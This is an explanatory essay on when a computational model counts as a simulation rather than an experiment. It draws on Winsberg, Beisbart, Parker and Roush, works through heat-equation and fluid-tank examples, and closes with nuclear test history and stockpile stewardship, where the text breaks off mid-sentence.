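# Simulation versus experiment: when a computational model counts as a simulation rather than a physical test

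## What simulation and experiment mean

Scientists run an experiment when they set up chosen conditions in a real system and watch what happens. They can also work out how the system would behave by using a stand-in for it, now usually a computer program, which is called simulation. Computer simulation entered science through meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026). It has since spread to many other fields, including astrophysics, economics and medicine.

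To learn how heat spreads along a metal rod, a physicist can hold one end in a flame and measure the temperature along its length with thermometers. She can also write a program that stores a temperature for each of fifty points on the rod and repeatedly updates them. Both procedures may produce the same table of figures, but only the experiment heats a rod. The program produces a list of numbers, and although running it warms the processor slightly, that warming is unrelated to the rod.

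A list describing a hot rod is clearly not a hot rod. The difference between a simulation and the thing it simulates is harder to state when the program computes evolution or brain activity, and philosophers disagree about whether a mind run on a computer would be a mind or only a representation of one. Some definitions help, if they do not settle such cases in advance.

### Object, target and experiment

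The *object* of an investigation is the system that a researcher intervenes on or runs, and the *target* is the system she wants to learn about. If she heats a rod to learn about that rod, the rod is both object and target. If she heats it to learn how girders behave in a burning building, the rod is the object and the girders are the target, and she needs some argument that girders will do what the rod did. If she instead runs a program that simulates the rod, the object is a computer and the target is the rod.

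Experiments, like simulations, can study one thing to learn about another. Economists, for example, have run small markets among people in a classroom to understand markets outside it. The social scientists Gilbert and Troitzsch wrote in 1999 that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest, while a simulator experiments with a model of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many real experiments don't fit this description.

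The philosopher Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, gives three conditions that every experiment, such as heating the rod, must meet. The researcher must intervene on some system X, observe X, and do both above all to find out how X behaves and how it reacts to the intervention. X has to exist in space and time, but it need not be in a laboratory. Tipping a chemical into a pond to see what happens would qualify.

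All the conditions must concern the same X. An astronomer who adjusts a telescope to observe a star has not experimented on the star, because she intervened only on the telescope. The experimenter must also aim to learn about X. A potter pushes clay about and watches how it responds, but she normally uses what she sees only to shape the pot. If she handles a new sort of clay to learn how it behaves, she is experimenting. Beisbart presents the conditions as necessary but not as a complete definition. They rule out thought experiments and also "natural experiments", in which nobody intervenes, and he grants that this is slightly stricter than ordinary usage. Philosophers dispute whether someone who runs a simulation also meets the conditions, with the computer as X.

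### Narrow and broad senses of simulation

In the narrow sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a computer simulation is a program, run on a computer, that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. For the rod, the model is the heat equation:

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

Here T is temperature, t is time, x is position along the rod and α is a constant that depends on the metal. In words, a point warms when its neighbours are on average hotter than it is, and it warms faster the bigger the gap. A computer cannot work through infinitely many points, so the programmer picks a finite number at equal distances and replaces the equation with a rule for getting from one moment to the next:

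new value = old value + r × (left neighbour − 2 × old value + right neighbour)

The number r combines α with the spacing of the points and the length of the time step. If r is ¼ and a point at 60 degrees has neighbours at 80 and 60, its new value is 60 + ¼ × (80 − 120 + 60), which is 65. The program does this for every point, then repeats the calculation with the new values. The results only approximate a solution of the original equation. They can also vary with the machine, the programming language and the compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, so a simulation in the narrow sense is strictly a particular implementation on a particular computer.

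In the broad sense, simulation is the whole method of study: choosing the model, coding it, displaying and interpreting the output, and justifying conclusions about the target. The philosopher Eric Winsberg calls this a simulation study. He stresses that its results are not automatically reliable, because researchers make many choices that neither mathematics nor theory dictates, such as those made to save computing time. Much misunderstanding comes from mixing the two senses. The rod program can fairly be called an equation solver in the narrow sense, but a physicist who says that she learned something about rods from it is talking about the whole study.

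Stephan Hartmann defined simulation in 1996 as the imitation of one process by another, which is broad enough that it would cover a model harbour in a wave tank. Usually, though, a simulation is a computer program that steps a model through time.

### From voltages to temperatures

Inside an ordinary computer, the "65 degrees" in the example is a pattern of voltages. Interpreting that pattern as a temperature takes several steps, and each step leaves out some detail.

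Engineers begin by grouping voltages into bits. A voltage can take any value within a range, and it drifts with heat, interference and small manufacturing flaws. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) describe a circuit that codes a picture as continuous voltages and passes it through a chain of components. Each component adds a slight error, and the image comes out blurred because a slightly wrong voltage looks just like a correct voltage for a slightly different picture. Engineers avoid this by recognising only two values. In a simple scheme from Agarwal and Lang's *Circuits and Electronics* (2007), anything between 0 and 2.5 volts counts as a 0 and anything between 2.5 and 5 volts as a 1, so 0.2 volts of noise does not change the message. Practical designs also leave a "forbidden zone" between the two ranges, where the designer guarantees nothing, because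 telling apart voltages close to a single threshold takes expensive parts.

The exact voltage no longer matters at this point. A wire at 3.9 volts and a wire at 4.6 volts are in different physical states, but both carry a 1. The designer chooses which voltage range represents 0 and which represents 1. *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a switch, where up may represent 0 and down 1, or the reverse.

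Suppose seven wires carry the bits 1000001. If each place stands for a power of two, the bits represent 64 + 1, or 65. In two's complement, a convention for writing positive and negative numbers, the leading place counts as minus 64, so the same bits represent −63. In ASCII, a standard code for English text, they represent the letter A. Once the programmer has fixed a convention, she can ignore what carries the bits, because holes in a punched card could represent the same 65.

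The number 65 represents the temperature at the twentieth point of a rod only because the programmer gave it that meaning when she wrote the program. When she reads it this way, she ignores its format and its address in memory, but she adds much more by supplying a unit, a place and a material. She left out more at an earlier stage, when she ignored the rod's colour, weight, grain and everything else about it except heat at fifty points. The same equation also describes dye spreading through still water in a narrow tube, so a chemist could read the entire run as a record of dye concentrations without changing any voltages in the computer.

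The *data abstraction layer* is the level at which engineers group physical states into symbols. It lets a programmer write rules for the symbols and ignore the physics beneath. Charge still moves, each wire takes a little time to change its voltage, and the chip gives off heat, but these events do not follow the heat in the rod in any simple way. For example, six of the seven bits flip when a stored value rises from 60 to 65, but only one flips when it jumps from 0 to 64.

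Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, use this translation between physical states and symbols to distinguish computing from experimenting. In an experiment, the researcher describes a physical system in abstract terms and uses her theory to predict its later description, m′. She then lets the system change and describes its final state in the same terms, as m\*. She keeps the theory if |m′ − m\*| is smaller than a tolerance ε, which she sets to suit her purpose. A computer user starts with an abstract problem, encodes it in the machine, lets the machine run, and decodes its final state. She takes the result to be what she would have got by working through the rule herself. She can skip calculating m′ because engineers have already tested the machine.

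If the theory gives 65 and the thermometer on the rod reads 58, the physicist has reason to doubt the theory once she has checked the thermometer. The OPERA experiment announced faster-than-light neutrinos in 2011, and the fault turned out to be in a cable. If the update rule gives 65 and the computer prints 58, she looks for a fault in the machine or its setup rather than revising the rule. A simulation of the rod requires both that the hardware follow the rule and that the rule fit the metal, and a computer can follow a rule correctly even when the rule is false of rods.

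### Something to imitate

Whether a system's contents can affect the outside world does not determine whether it is a simulation. *Consciousness and Emulation* (2021), a blog post, gives the example of a terrarium. Its insects and plants affect the room no more than a virtual machine (a program that behaves like a separate computer) affects the computer that hosts it, yet most people would not call the terrarium a simulation. Simulations also affect things outside them, because people act on the results and the hardware makes heat and noise.

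The terrarium doesn't imitate anything. Someone has closed it off and watches it, but its beetles don't represent other beetles. If an ecologist began using it to represent a forest floor, it would become a simulation in Hartmann's wide sense, even though its contents hadn't changed. A virtual machine can emulate an x86 processor, a type common in personal computers, because a detailed specification describes what such a processor does, and the program either meets that specification or doesn't.

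A simulation can misrepresent its target. Paul Humphreys's 2004 definition required a simulation to represent its target correctly, but Ramón Alvarado dropped that requirement in 2023, asking only that someone designed the simulation to mimic another system or supposed that it did. That seems right, since a forecast that gets the weather wrong is still a simulation of the weather. The target need not exist either. Beisbart notes that some simulations assume laws of nature that differ from ours.

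It is unclear whether some calculations count as simulations. For example, a programmer can estimate π by scattering random points over a square with a circle inscribed in it and finding the share that land in the circle, which is about π/4. Some philosophers deny that this is a simulation, because it mimics nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it mimics an imaginary process, dropping objects on a sheet of paper. That may be so, but one can imagine a process for almost any calculation, so a definition that allowed imaginary processes would exclude very little.

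The same issue came up in a forum discussion about whether our universe runs on somebody's computer. One participant supposed that its makers had chosen some simple physical laws to see what they would produce, and called the result a simulation. Critch (2026), in the comments under *Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal*, used "simulation" only for a computed world that mimics some other world, and "digital vivarium" for one that somebody makes as a new home for a new kind of life. Suppose a person uses a laptop to create thirteen-tentacled creatures that resemble nothing she believes to exist, with computers of their own that work unlike any of ours. These creatures run on a computer, but they are not a simulation in Critch's sense because they don't mimic anything.

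The other participant agreed that this definition was better but still thought that we live in a simulation. They argued that other civilisations would expect our physical laws to hold somewhere in reality, and would run a world like ours to predict what happens there. Critch replied that a world can have causes without anyone having had a reason to make it.

"Simulated" often suggests "unreal", but it can't mean that for the tentacled creatures, because there is no original for them to fall short of. The lack of an original doesn't show that they are alive. Critch holds that artificial life is still life, but to show that this is true of these creatures, one would have to examine the process running on the laptop.

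### Three questions

Three questions separate these issues, and they apply to a herd of cattle or a model of a brain as well as to a rod.

1. What physical process is running?
2. Is the claim about that process or about another system?
3. Does the property at issue belong to the process itself, or only to what its states are read as?

When a flame heats metal, the physical process is the conduction of heat through the metal. In a computer simulation of this, the physical process is the movement of charge through transistors, as it would be if the program simulated galaxies.

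It is easy to miss whether a claim concerns the running process, because the results of simulations and experiments can look identical on paper. Beisbart compares two print-outs. One comes from a thermometer that records the temperature of a room every ten minutes. The air in the room helped to cause the marks on the paper, and a reader who knows this learns about the room. The other comes from a simulation of a star and gives its surface temperature as 1.2 in some unit. A computer caused those marks, but the reader typically learns nothing about the computer. The reader takes the figure as a statement about the star, and whether that statement is true depends on the model.

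One can test whether a property belongs to the physical system itself or only to a reading of it by changing the reading, leaving the physics alone, and checking whether the property is still there. The rod's heat passes this test because the rod will burn a hand however anyone interprets the thermometer. The program's 65 degrees fails, since the chemist reads the same value as a concentration of dye. The run's duration, the power it drew and the temperature of the chip all pass, and so, arguably, does the way each stored value came to depend on its neighbours. A single run can therefore have some properties in its own right and others only under a reading. The hard cases are properties such as evolving or being conscious, because people disagree about which kind they are.

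## A shock wave studied in a tank and in a program

An experiment and a simulation can have the same target. *A tale of two methods* (Winsberg, 2009) describes two physicists who both study how a pair of fluids interact at supersonic speed when a shock wave passes through them. A shock wave is a very thin front that moves faster than sound, and pressure and density jump across it.

The first physicist has a tank of fluid that contains spheres, cylinders and bubbles of gas, and a mechanism that sends a shock through it. The second has only a computer. She starts from the theory of fluids, works out a step-by-step method for calculating this kind of flow, and turns it into a program. Both try different speeds, densities and shapes, and look for patterns in pictures of the flow.

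In Winsberg's example, two physicists want to understand the supersonic jets of gas that form when a black hole draws gas in. Neither can experiment on a jet, so he studies a shock wave in a tank of fluid and she studies one in a computer program. It seems obvious that he studies a fluid while she only works out the consequences of some equations, but the tank and the computer both differ hugely from a jet in size and composition. Each physicist therefore needs an argument that what happens in the object studied, the tank or the computer, also happens in the target, the jet. Philosophers call a result *internally valid* if it is true of the object and *externally valid* if it also holds for the target.

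A shock travels through fluid in the tank, while charge moves through transistors in the computer. Both physicists make claims about another system, the jet. But the tank contains a real shock wave, because the fluid behind the shock gets denser however anyone interprets it, whereas the "density" in the program is a stored number that could equally represent something else. Hardly anyone disputes this, but philosophers disagree about whether the difference makes the two physicists' work different in kind, and whether it makes the results from the tank more trustworthy than those from the program.

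### Matching a tank to its target

A small model does not automatically behave like the large thing it stands for. Engineers who test models in wind tunnels and water tanks often match a quantity called the Reynolds number:

Re = vL/ν

Here v is the speed of the flow, L is the length of the object in it, and ν is the fluid's kinematic viscosity, which is its stickiness divided by its density. The Reynolds number compares the fluid's inertia, or tendency to keep moving, with the friction that slows it. If two flows have the same shape and the same Reynolds number, and only inertia and friction matter, they form the same pattern at different sizes.

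Suppose a car 4 metres long drives at 15 metres per second. The kinematic viscosity of air, ν, is about 0.000015 square metres per second, so the car's Reynolds number is 4 million. Water is more viscous than air, but it is so much denser that its ν is only about 0.000001. A one-tenth-scale model, 0.4 metres long, therefore reaches the same Reynolds number in water at 10 metres per second, and the eddies around it match those around the car.

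Water at that speed still pushes the small model about 3.7 times as hard as air pushes the real car, so the engineer has to convert every force she measures. She needs theory both to choose the speed and to convert the forces.

The engineer also needs to know whether matching the Reynolds number is enough, and for shock waves it isn't. Whether a shock forms depends on the Mach number, the speed of the flow divided by the speed of sound. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second in air and 1,480 in water. Air flowing at 400 metres per second past an aircraft is supersonic, at Mach 1.2, and produces shocks. If the engineer matches only the Reynolds number, she runs her one-tenth-scale model in water at 267 metres per second, or Mach 0.18, and gets no shock. Water is therefore a bad substitute for air in this test, even though it was a good one in the other.

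### Matching a program to its target

A program can fail to match its target in ways that no tank could. The rule for updating temperatures along a rod was:

new value = old value + r × (left neighbour − 2 × old value + right neighbour)

Suppose three neighbouring points are at 0, 100 and 0 degrees. If the step ratio r is 0.25, the middle point's new value is 100 + 0.25 × (0 − 200 + 0), which is 50. The hot spot has cooled, as it should. If r is 1, the new value is 100 + 1 × (0 − 200 + 0), which is −100.

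No rod could do this. Heat flows from hotter places to colder ones, so a hot spot between two points at 0 degrees can cool towards 0 but cannot go past it. The computer has made no mistake, because −100 is what the rule gives. One can see the trouble by rearranging the rule:

new value = (1 − 2r) × old value + r × (left neighbour + right neighbour)

As long as r is no more than ½, the new value is a weighted average of three old values, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. When r is above ½, the point's own old value has a negative weight, and repeating the step can produce growing swings. For example, if r is 1 and a long row of points starts at 0 except for a single 100, the value at that point goes from 100 to −100 and then to 300.

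The programmer can avoid this by taking shorter time steps, since r grows with the length of the step. r also grows as the points get closer together, so if she halves their spacing to get a sharper picture, she must cut the time step to a quarter to keep r the same.

The value of 50 isn't exact either. If the outer points stay at 0 and she covers the same stretch of time in two steps with r at 0.125, the middle value falls to 75 and then to 56.25. With ever smaller time steps, it approaches 60.7. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seeing whether results converge like this is an important way to check a program when nobody has an exact solution. This check is part of what engineers call verification, and it cannot show that the equation was right for the metal.

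Shock waves are hard to simulate because a real shock is far thinner than the gap between neighbouring points in a typical fluid program. Programmers often add *artificial viscosity*, which means treating the fluid as much stickier than it is. This spreads the shock over several points and keeps the calculation stable. Winsberg calls this a fiction, but he does not think it makes the whole model a fiction. The second physicist knows that her simulated gas is too sticky, and she uses artificial viscosity because programs that include it have worked well before.

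### Is running a simulation an experiment?

Scientists who run simulations often speak of "numerical experiments" and call the output "data". The philosophers Norton and Suppe took this literally, writing in 2001 that simulation modelling "is just another form of experimentation". They argued that a simulation can detect things about the world under controlled conditions, as a laboratory instrument can, if certain formal relations hold between a base model, the physical system it describes and the computer running the algorithm.

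The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that hardly any real simulation meets such strict conditions. The fluid program seems not to meet them, because it makes the gas artificially viscous. If Norton and Suppe's account fits only a few simulations, it can't explain why scientists are right to rely on the rest.

The philosopher Wendy Parker defended a version that does not require such a close match. She defined an experiment as an activity in which someone intervenes on a system to see how properties of interest change, if at all. She defined a simulation as a series of states that represents another series of states. Because a simulation in this sense isn't an activity, she compared experiments with what she called a computer simulation study. Jebeile (2017) explains in *Computer Simulation, Experiment, and Novelty* that such a study includes setting the computer's starting state,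 running the program, and collecting information about what changes, such as the values in memory or the colours on the screen. Parker concluded that a computer simulation study is a material experiment on a programmed digital computer.

Jebeile's example of flow past a solid cylinder shows the appeal of this. An experimenter can change the speed of the water in a tunnel until vortices appear, and a researcher running a simulation can type in different speeds until vortices appear on the screen. Both change something physical and observe the result.

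On Parker's definitions, both of Winsberg's physicists are running experiments and using simulations. The fluid in the tank and the computer both pass through states that represent the states of a jet. Winsberg compares the two terms to "car" and "driving", which describe different aspects of the same trip. He finds Parker's definitions useful, but points out that people also use "simulation" for an activity they contrast with ordinary experiments, and the definitions don't explain that contrast.

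Beisbart denies that simulation studies always include an experiment on the computer. He holds that an experimenter must observe the system she intervenes on, and a scientist who reads a star's temperature from a print-out has usually observed nothing about the processor. He also describes a scientist who submits her program to a network that assigns it to a machine at random, and who may never find out which machine ran it. In other cases, one machine takes in the starting values and another produces the results, so she intervenes on one computer and observes another.

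One could reply that the print-out is part of the hardware, so reading it is a way of observing the hardware. Beisbart accepts that this reply is natural, and he offers the network case partly to answer it. One could then count the whole network as the hardware, but he thinks the only reason to draw the boundary there is to save the theory. He also admits that some runs are experiments on computers, for example when an engineer runs a program to test how accurately a machine calculates. His argument therefore counts against the claim that every simulation includes such an experiment, but Parker could still be right about many simulations.

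Beisbart has a good argument that the experiment on the computer isn't what makes a simulation informative, and if he is right, this dispute matters less. He imagines a mathematical genius who can carry out any algorithm within milliseconds and makes the same kinds of error as a computer. Scientists could use her results exactly as they now use the results of simulations, with the same worries about them, but nobody would say that they were experimenting on her brain. Hardware can fail, as Parker stressed, and this affects how far one should trust the results, but the same is true of looking up an old file on a computer, which isn't an experiment.

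### Experiments on the target

Beisbart also considers whether a simulation could be an experiment on its target, the jet in Winsberg's example. The philosopher Margaret Morrison seemed sympathetic to a similar view. She pointed out that much experimental work in particle physics and astrophysics happens after an instrument has taken its measurements, when researchers vary values in a theoretical model and compare the results. She argued that if this is experimenting, then running a simulation is on a par with it. However, the particle physicist's measurements came from particles. A simulation may also use measurements of its target, but the later states it computes are not further measurements.

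Someone who types numbers into a computer and reads the output neither intervenes on a jet nor observes one. Beisbart adds a less obvious objection, which he calls the over-control argument. An experimenter has to make many assumptions, but they must not already imply the result, or she could not learn from the system's reaction. In a simulation without random elements, the program and the starting values do imply the result, as long as the hardware works.

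His example is the experiment that Michelson and Morley ran in 1887 to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, a substance that physicists then believed carried light. They needed a complicated apparatus and many assumptions to interpret what they saw, but none of these determined whether they would detect any motion. A programmer simulating the experiment would have to assume, at least implicitly, that the Earth moves relative to the ether or that it doesn't, and her result would follow from that assumption.

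One objection to this comes from fluid dynamics. Physicists know the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but often cannot solve them. If a physicist experiments on a fluid because she can't solve the equations, they and the starting conditions already imply what will happen, so her experiment looks over-controlled too. Beisbart answers that she could run the same experiment without knowing the equations. A programmer has to put the equations, or some other rule, into the program.

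This seems right. A thermometer reading from a rod can give physicists reason to doubt their theory of heat, but the program's −100 shows only that the programmer chose a bad step ratio. A simulation can show that two assumptions conflict, but it cannot by itself show that its own assumptions are false. Its results may still be useful and unexpected. Whether simulations can surprise researchers in the same way as experiments is a separate dispute, which comes up again with digital evolution.

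Beisbart suggests that many simulations model possible experiments. Setting the starting values stands in for an intervention, and reading the output stands in for an observation. A cosmologist can "choose" how matter was distributed in the early universe and see what kinds of galaxies form, which models an experiment that no human could carry out. Some simulations only follow what their target actually does, with no imagined intervention, and he doesn't count these as modeling experiments. The modeling relationship explains why simulations and experiments look so similar, and why that similarity doesn't make a simulation an experiment.

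Two recent proposals avoid classifying computer simulations as either models or experiments. Ramón Alvarado argued in 2023 that a computer simulation is a scientific instrument. Unlike a model, which can exist as a written specification that nobody runs, a simulation has to run on some device, and scientists refine and calibrate it over time as they would a microscope. An instrument that works badly is still an instrument, which fits his broad definition of simulation. Juan Durán wrote in 2024 that computer simulation is a scientific method in its own right, because it extends the mathematics that researchers can handle and so what they can model, predict and explain.

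These views describe the second physicist's work better than the claim that she is experimenting on her computer. But calling the simulation an instrument can mislead, because nothing in her computer responds to the jet the way a thermometer responds to the heat of a room. To trust the simulation, she needs reasons to trust the model as well as evidence that the computer works.

### Does shared material matter?

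The philosopher Francesco Guala, developing an idea of Herbert Simon's, argued in 2002 that experiments and simulations differ in how the object being studied resembles the target. In an experiment the same material causes operate in both, while in a simulation the resemblance is only abstract and formal. Winsberg's example seems to fit this distinction well. The fluids in the tank have different densities and flow past each other at supersonic speeds, and friction and momentum affect them as they affect the gas in a jet. The computer is made of silicon and wire, so it resembles the gas only in an abstract and formal way.

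In *Experiments versus models*, the economist Mary Morgan described experiments as versions of the real world inside a laboratory, and models as artificial worlds that people build to represent the real one. She argued that experiments therefore have "greater potential to make strong inferences back to the world". This is the *materiality thesis*, which holds that experiments support stronger inferences because the object studied and its target are made of the same kind of stuff.

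Guala's distinction is hard to apply to computers that simulate computer parts. Engineers often simulate silicon devices on computers with silicon processors, so the object and the target share a material and some of the same physical causes. But the program would run just as well on a processor made from gallium arsenide, another semiconductor, so the argument doesn't depend on the shared silicon. Guala must have meant that the *relevant* similarity in an experiment is a similarity of material.

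Winsberg, following Parker, also objects that no experiment could fail on Guala's definition. If an investigation counts as an experiment only when the object and target really share the relevant causes, then one that used the wrong material was never an experiment. Galileo argued that a weight dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the mast's foot, and that a stone dropped from a tower on a rotating Earth would likewise land at the tower's base. A critic could have doubted that the same causes operate on a ship and on a turning planet. Oddly, Guala's definition implies that the two men would then have disagreed about whether Galileo was describing an experiment.

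As a repair, Parker suggested that experimenters *aim* for relevant material similarity and simulators for relevant formal similarity. Winsberg thinks the idea of formal similarity between two physical things is confused, because any two complicated objects are alike in form under some description and unlike under another. He says researchers can instead compare their best models of the two things.

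Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, finds the distinction between form and material clear enough. A wooden camshaft and a steel one share a form, for example, and a wooden table and a wooden chair share a material. But she doubts that the distinction can support the materiality thesis. A ball and a tyre can both be rubber and still move quite differently, so sharing a material gives no general reason to expect two things to behave alike.

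The scale models support the same conclusion. Water at the right speed imitates the flow of air around a car very well, but an engineer who tested the small model in air at 15 metres per second, because the real car moves through air, would get a Reynolds number that was off by a factor of ten. Parker's own example is that a computer simulation may be a better guide to the weather than a laboratory model made from the same materials as the atmosphere. She thinks the object and target need to be similar in the respects relevant to the question, and a shared material only sometimes ensures this. Parke makes a related argument against the thesis using bacteria in flasks.

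### How the two physicists would defend their results

Winsberg himself proposes that experiments and simulations differ in how researchers justify drawing conclusions about the target from the object they study. If asked why a tank should behave like a jet, the first physicist can answer that both contain fluids in supersonic motion, and that systems of the same kind should behave alike in the relevant respects. He doesn't need to know how to build a model of a jet. The second physicist can't give this answer because her computer is not the same kind of thing as a jet. She has to argue that she knows how to build good models of jets and that she used this knowledge to write the program.

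She can draw on three sorts of background knowledge: the theory of fluids, physical intuition about the case at hand, and computing techniques that have worked before, such as artificial viscosity. Someone simulating a river, for instance, might rely on physical intuition to assume that its flow stays close to a steady state. This knowledge gives her principles for building a model of the jet, but not a complete description of the jet's behaviour, which is what she is trying to find out.

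The first physicist also uses models. He may need one to decide whether vibrations from the floor are disturbing his tank. That model supports the internal validity of his result by helping to show that he has learned something true about the tank, but he does not use it to show that the tank resembles a jet. In a simulation, external validity rests on knowledge of how to model the target.

This account allows for failed experiments, since it depends on the argument researchers give and not on whether the argument is correct. It also explains why the silicon example is a simulation, because the engineer relies on her model of the device and not on the processor's material. It is less definite about the scale-model car. The engineer can say that air and water are both fluids, which sounds like the argument for an experiment. But she bases her choice of speed, and her confidence that it will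 work, on a theory of how air flows around the real car, which sounds like the argument for a simulation. Winsberg accepts that there may be some hybrid cases, and testing scale models, which engineers do routinely, looks like one.

He denies that experiments are always the better guide. We can learn more about the planets from a program that carefully calculates orbits from Newton's laws than from almost any laboratory apparatus he can imagine, because the knowledge behind the program is so secure. To compare the two studies of the jet, one would have to know how closely conditions in the tank match those in space, how much noise the apparatus adds, how fine the program's grid is and which forces each study leaves out.

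Winsberg does think that experiments come first in another sense, since scientists trust their principles for building models only because earlier experiments and observations have tested them. The meteorologist George Platzman made a similar point at a conference in Tokyo in 1960. He said that machines could replace experiments where people already understood fairly well how a system worked, but that experiments remained important where they did not.

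### When an experiment has the advantage

Roush thinks this concedes too little to experiments. She argues that a comparison of the two methods is fair only if both researchers ask the same question about the actual world, are equally skilled and start with the same background knowledge. Comparing a good simulation of the planets with a poor experiment on something else would not meet these conditions. Her claim is about how much an experiment would teach if someone could do it, so the fact that nobody can experiment on a black hole doesn't count against it.

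Her main example is the work of Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, who fired alpha particles at very thin gold foil and recorded where the particles went. Physicists knew in 1909 that alpha particles carry positive charge and are thousands of times heavier than electrons. They also knew that atoms contain electrons but are electrically neutral, so there had to be positive charge somewhere in the atom, but they did not know where. In the leading model, J. J. Thomson's, it was spread evenly throughout. Some alpha particles bounced almost straight back, and Ernest Rutherford explained this in 1911 by proposing that the atom has a tiny, dense nucleus.

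A programmer in 1909 with a modern computer but no extra knowledge of atoms could program the known charges and masses and the force between them, but she would also have to decide where to put the atom's positive charge. The scattering pattern would depend on whether she spread the charge out or concentrated it in the middle. She could try both, roughly as Thomson and Rutherford did with mathematics, but this wouldn't tell her what real alpha particles do. Geiger and Marsden did not have to choose, because the charge in the gold was already arranged in some way, and that arrangement affected how the alpha particles scattered.

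Guala had called this treating part of a system as a "black box", and thought shared material made it legitimate. Roush replaces shared material with membership of a kind. The experiment has the advantage only if something unknown affects the result and the experimenter can interpret the result without knowing what it is. The object and the target must also belong to a kind whose members one can expect to share the unknown feature. Gold atoms are an unusually good example because physicists have reason to think that, apart from differences between isotopes, they are alike in every internal property.

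Other kinds are less reliable. Researchers have tested chemicals on mice because mice and humans are both mammals, but this works only if the relevant organs respond similarly, which critics of animal testing often doubt. Manufactured things can also qualify. Testers can rate a tyre model by driving on a few examples, without knowing the recipe for the rubber, because the factory makes them all alike. Some kinds don't depend on material. A cube as wide as a hollow cylinder won't fit inside it, whether they are made of wood or plastic.

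Roush grants that a simulation can be as good as an experiment if nothing unknown affects the answer, and that scientists rarely face a choice between two studies that are equal in every other way. When she wrote, for example, experimenters could not follow a folding protein atom by atom through its fastest stages, but simulators could calculate such stages from what they knew about the forces between atoms. The simulators checked their programs against measurable quantities, such as how quickly a protein folds. Roush argues that watching the atoms in a real protein would be better evidence, if someone could do it, because the protein would fold without anyone having to work out the forces first.

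Her argument is narrower than the materiality thesis but seems much easier to defend. Whether it favours the tank depends on what the physicists don't know about jets. If they don't understand how two fluids mix behind a shock, the first physicist can still observe the mixing in his tank. He can apply the result to jets if he has reason to think that their gas mixes in the same way. But if magnetic forces shape the jet and the fluids in the tank don't respond to them, he will never see their effects there. The second physicist can add those forces to her program once someone has worked out how they act.

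## Nuclear weapons tests and the codes that replaced them

Geiger and Marsden did not need to know how charge was arranged inside gold atoms before they fired particles at them. Similarly, people can test a nuclear weapon without fully understanding it, because the explosion depends on everything in the device, including whatever its designers have misunderstood. The United States gave up evidence from such tests in 1992, when it stopped exploding nuclear weapons. Since then it has relied on smaller experiments and on computer programs, which weapons scientists usually call codes.

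### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, American scientists exploded a thermonuclear device, which gets energy from fusing light atoms, at Bikini in the Pacific. They had predicted that the test, named Castle Bravo, would yield 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. It yielded 15 megatons, the energy of 15 million tons of TNT. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

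The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, forms of the element with different masses, and the designers supposedly assumed that only one would react. This account appears on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, in popular histories of the bomb and in some internal Los Alamos documents. It is plausible because physicists had not studied the relevant reaction of the heavier isotope, lithium-7, in any detail before the test, and their estimate of how readily it happens rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

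*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project and the Quest for the H-Bomb* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) nevertheless concludes that the story is false. Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, report that the laboratory's modern codes show lithium-7 adding little to Bravo's yield. Because this contradicted what people at their laboratory had long believed, they asked Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, to check the result. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's codes on the same problem and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the 1954 calculations, perhaps in the equations that describe how materials behave under pressure, but think nobody may ever fully understand the cause.

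A physical test can reveal an error before anyone knows its cause. Bravo showed that the forecast was wrong by about a factor of two, and it would have done so whatever the mistake was. If the mistake was in the scientists' assumptions, a modern computer simulation based on the same assumptions would have repeated it.

But the scientists could not tell from the explosion which assumption to change. The yield was too high and they had underestimated a reaction, and for decades people believed that the reaction had caused the high yield. A simulation can help here in a way that a test can't, because a researcher can run the same explosion with and without a reaction and keep everything else fixed. The agreement between the two laboratories' codes makes the correction more credible, although it is better evidence against a programming error than against a mistake that both laboratories share.

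### Four substitutes for an explosion

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) gives the official US count of the country's explosive nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 as 1,054. Congress passed a temporary moratorium in 1992, and later presidents kept to it. In 1993 the government set up the stockpile stewardship programme to maintain confidence in its weapons without exploding any. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs the programme. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces assess whether the weapons are still safe and reliable.

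In place of new tests, weapons scientists draw on records of past tests, computer codes, subcritical experiments and laser fusion. The records came from real explosions, so they are not simulations. But the devices tested were new, and today's weapons have spent decades in storage. The Heritage Foundation's *The Necessity of Testing Our Nuclear Weapons*, which argues for new tests, puts the age of the youngest at 36 years. To apply an old result to one of these weapons, scientists must either argue that ageing has changed nothing important or calculate the effect of the changes.

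The codes are simulations in the ordinary sense, so nothing explodes and the yield is only a stored number. Of the four, only the codes cover a complete explosion of a weapon in its present condition.

In a subcritical experiment, researchers compress nuclear material under conditions in which a chain reaction dies out. In a chain reaction, splitting atoms release neutrons that split other atoms. If 100 atoms split at first and each round of splitting is 0.9 times the size of the one before, the total never exceeds 1,000. If the factor is 1.1, about 11,700 atoms split in a single round fifty rounds later. Subcritical experiments stay below a factor of 1, so they produce no nuclear explosion, and neither the American moratorium nor the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits them. The United States had conducted 34 by May 2024, and the NNSA plans to reach three a year by the end of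 the decade.

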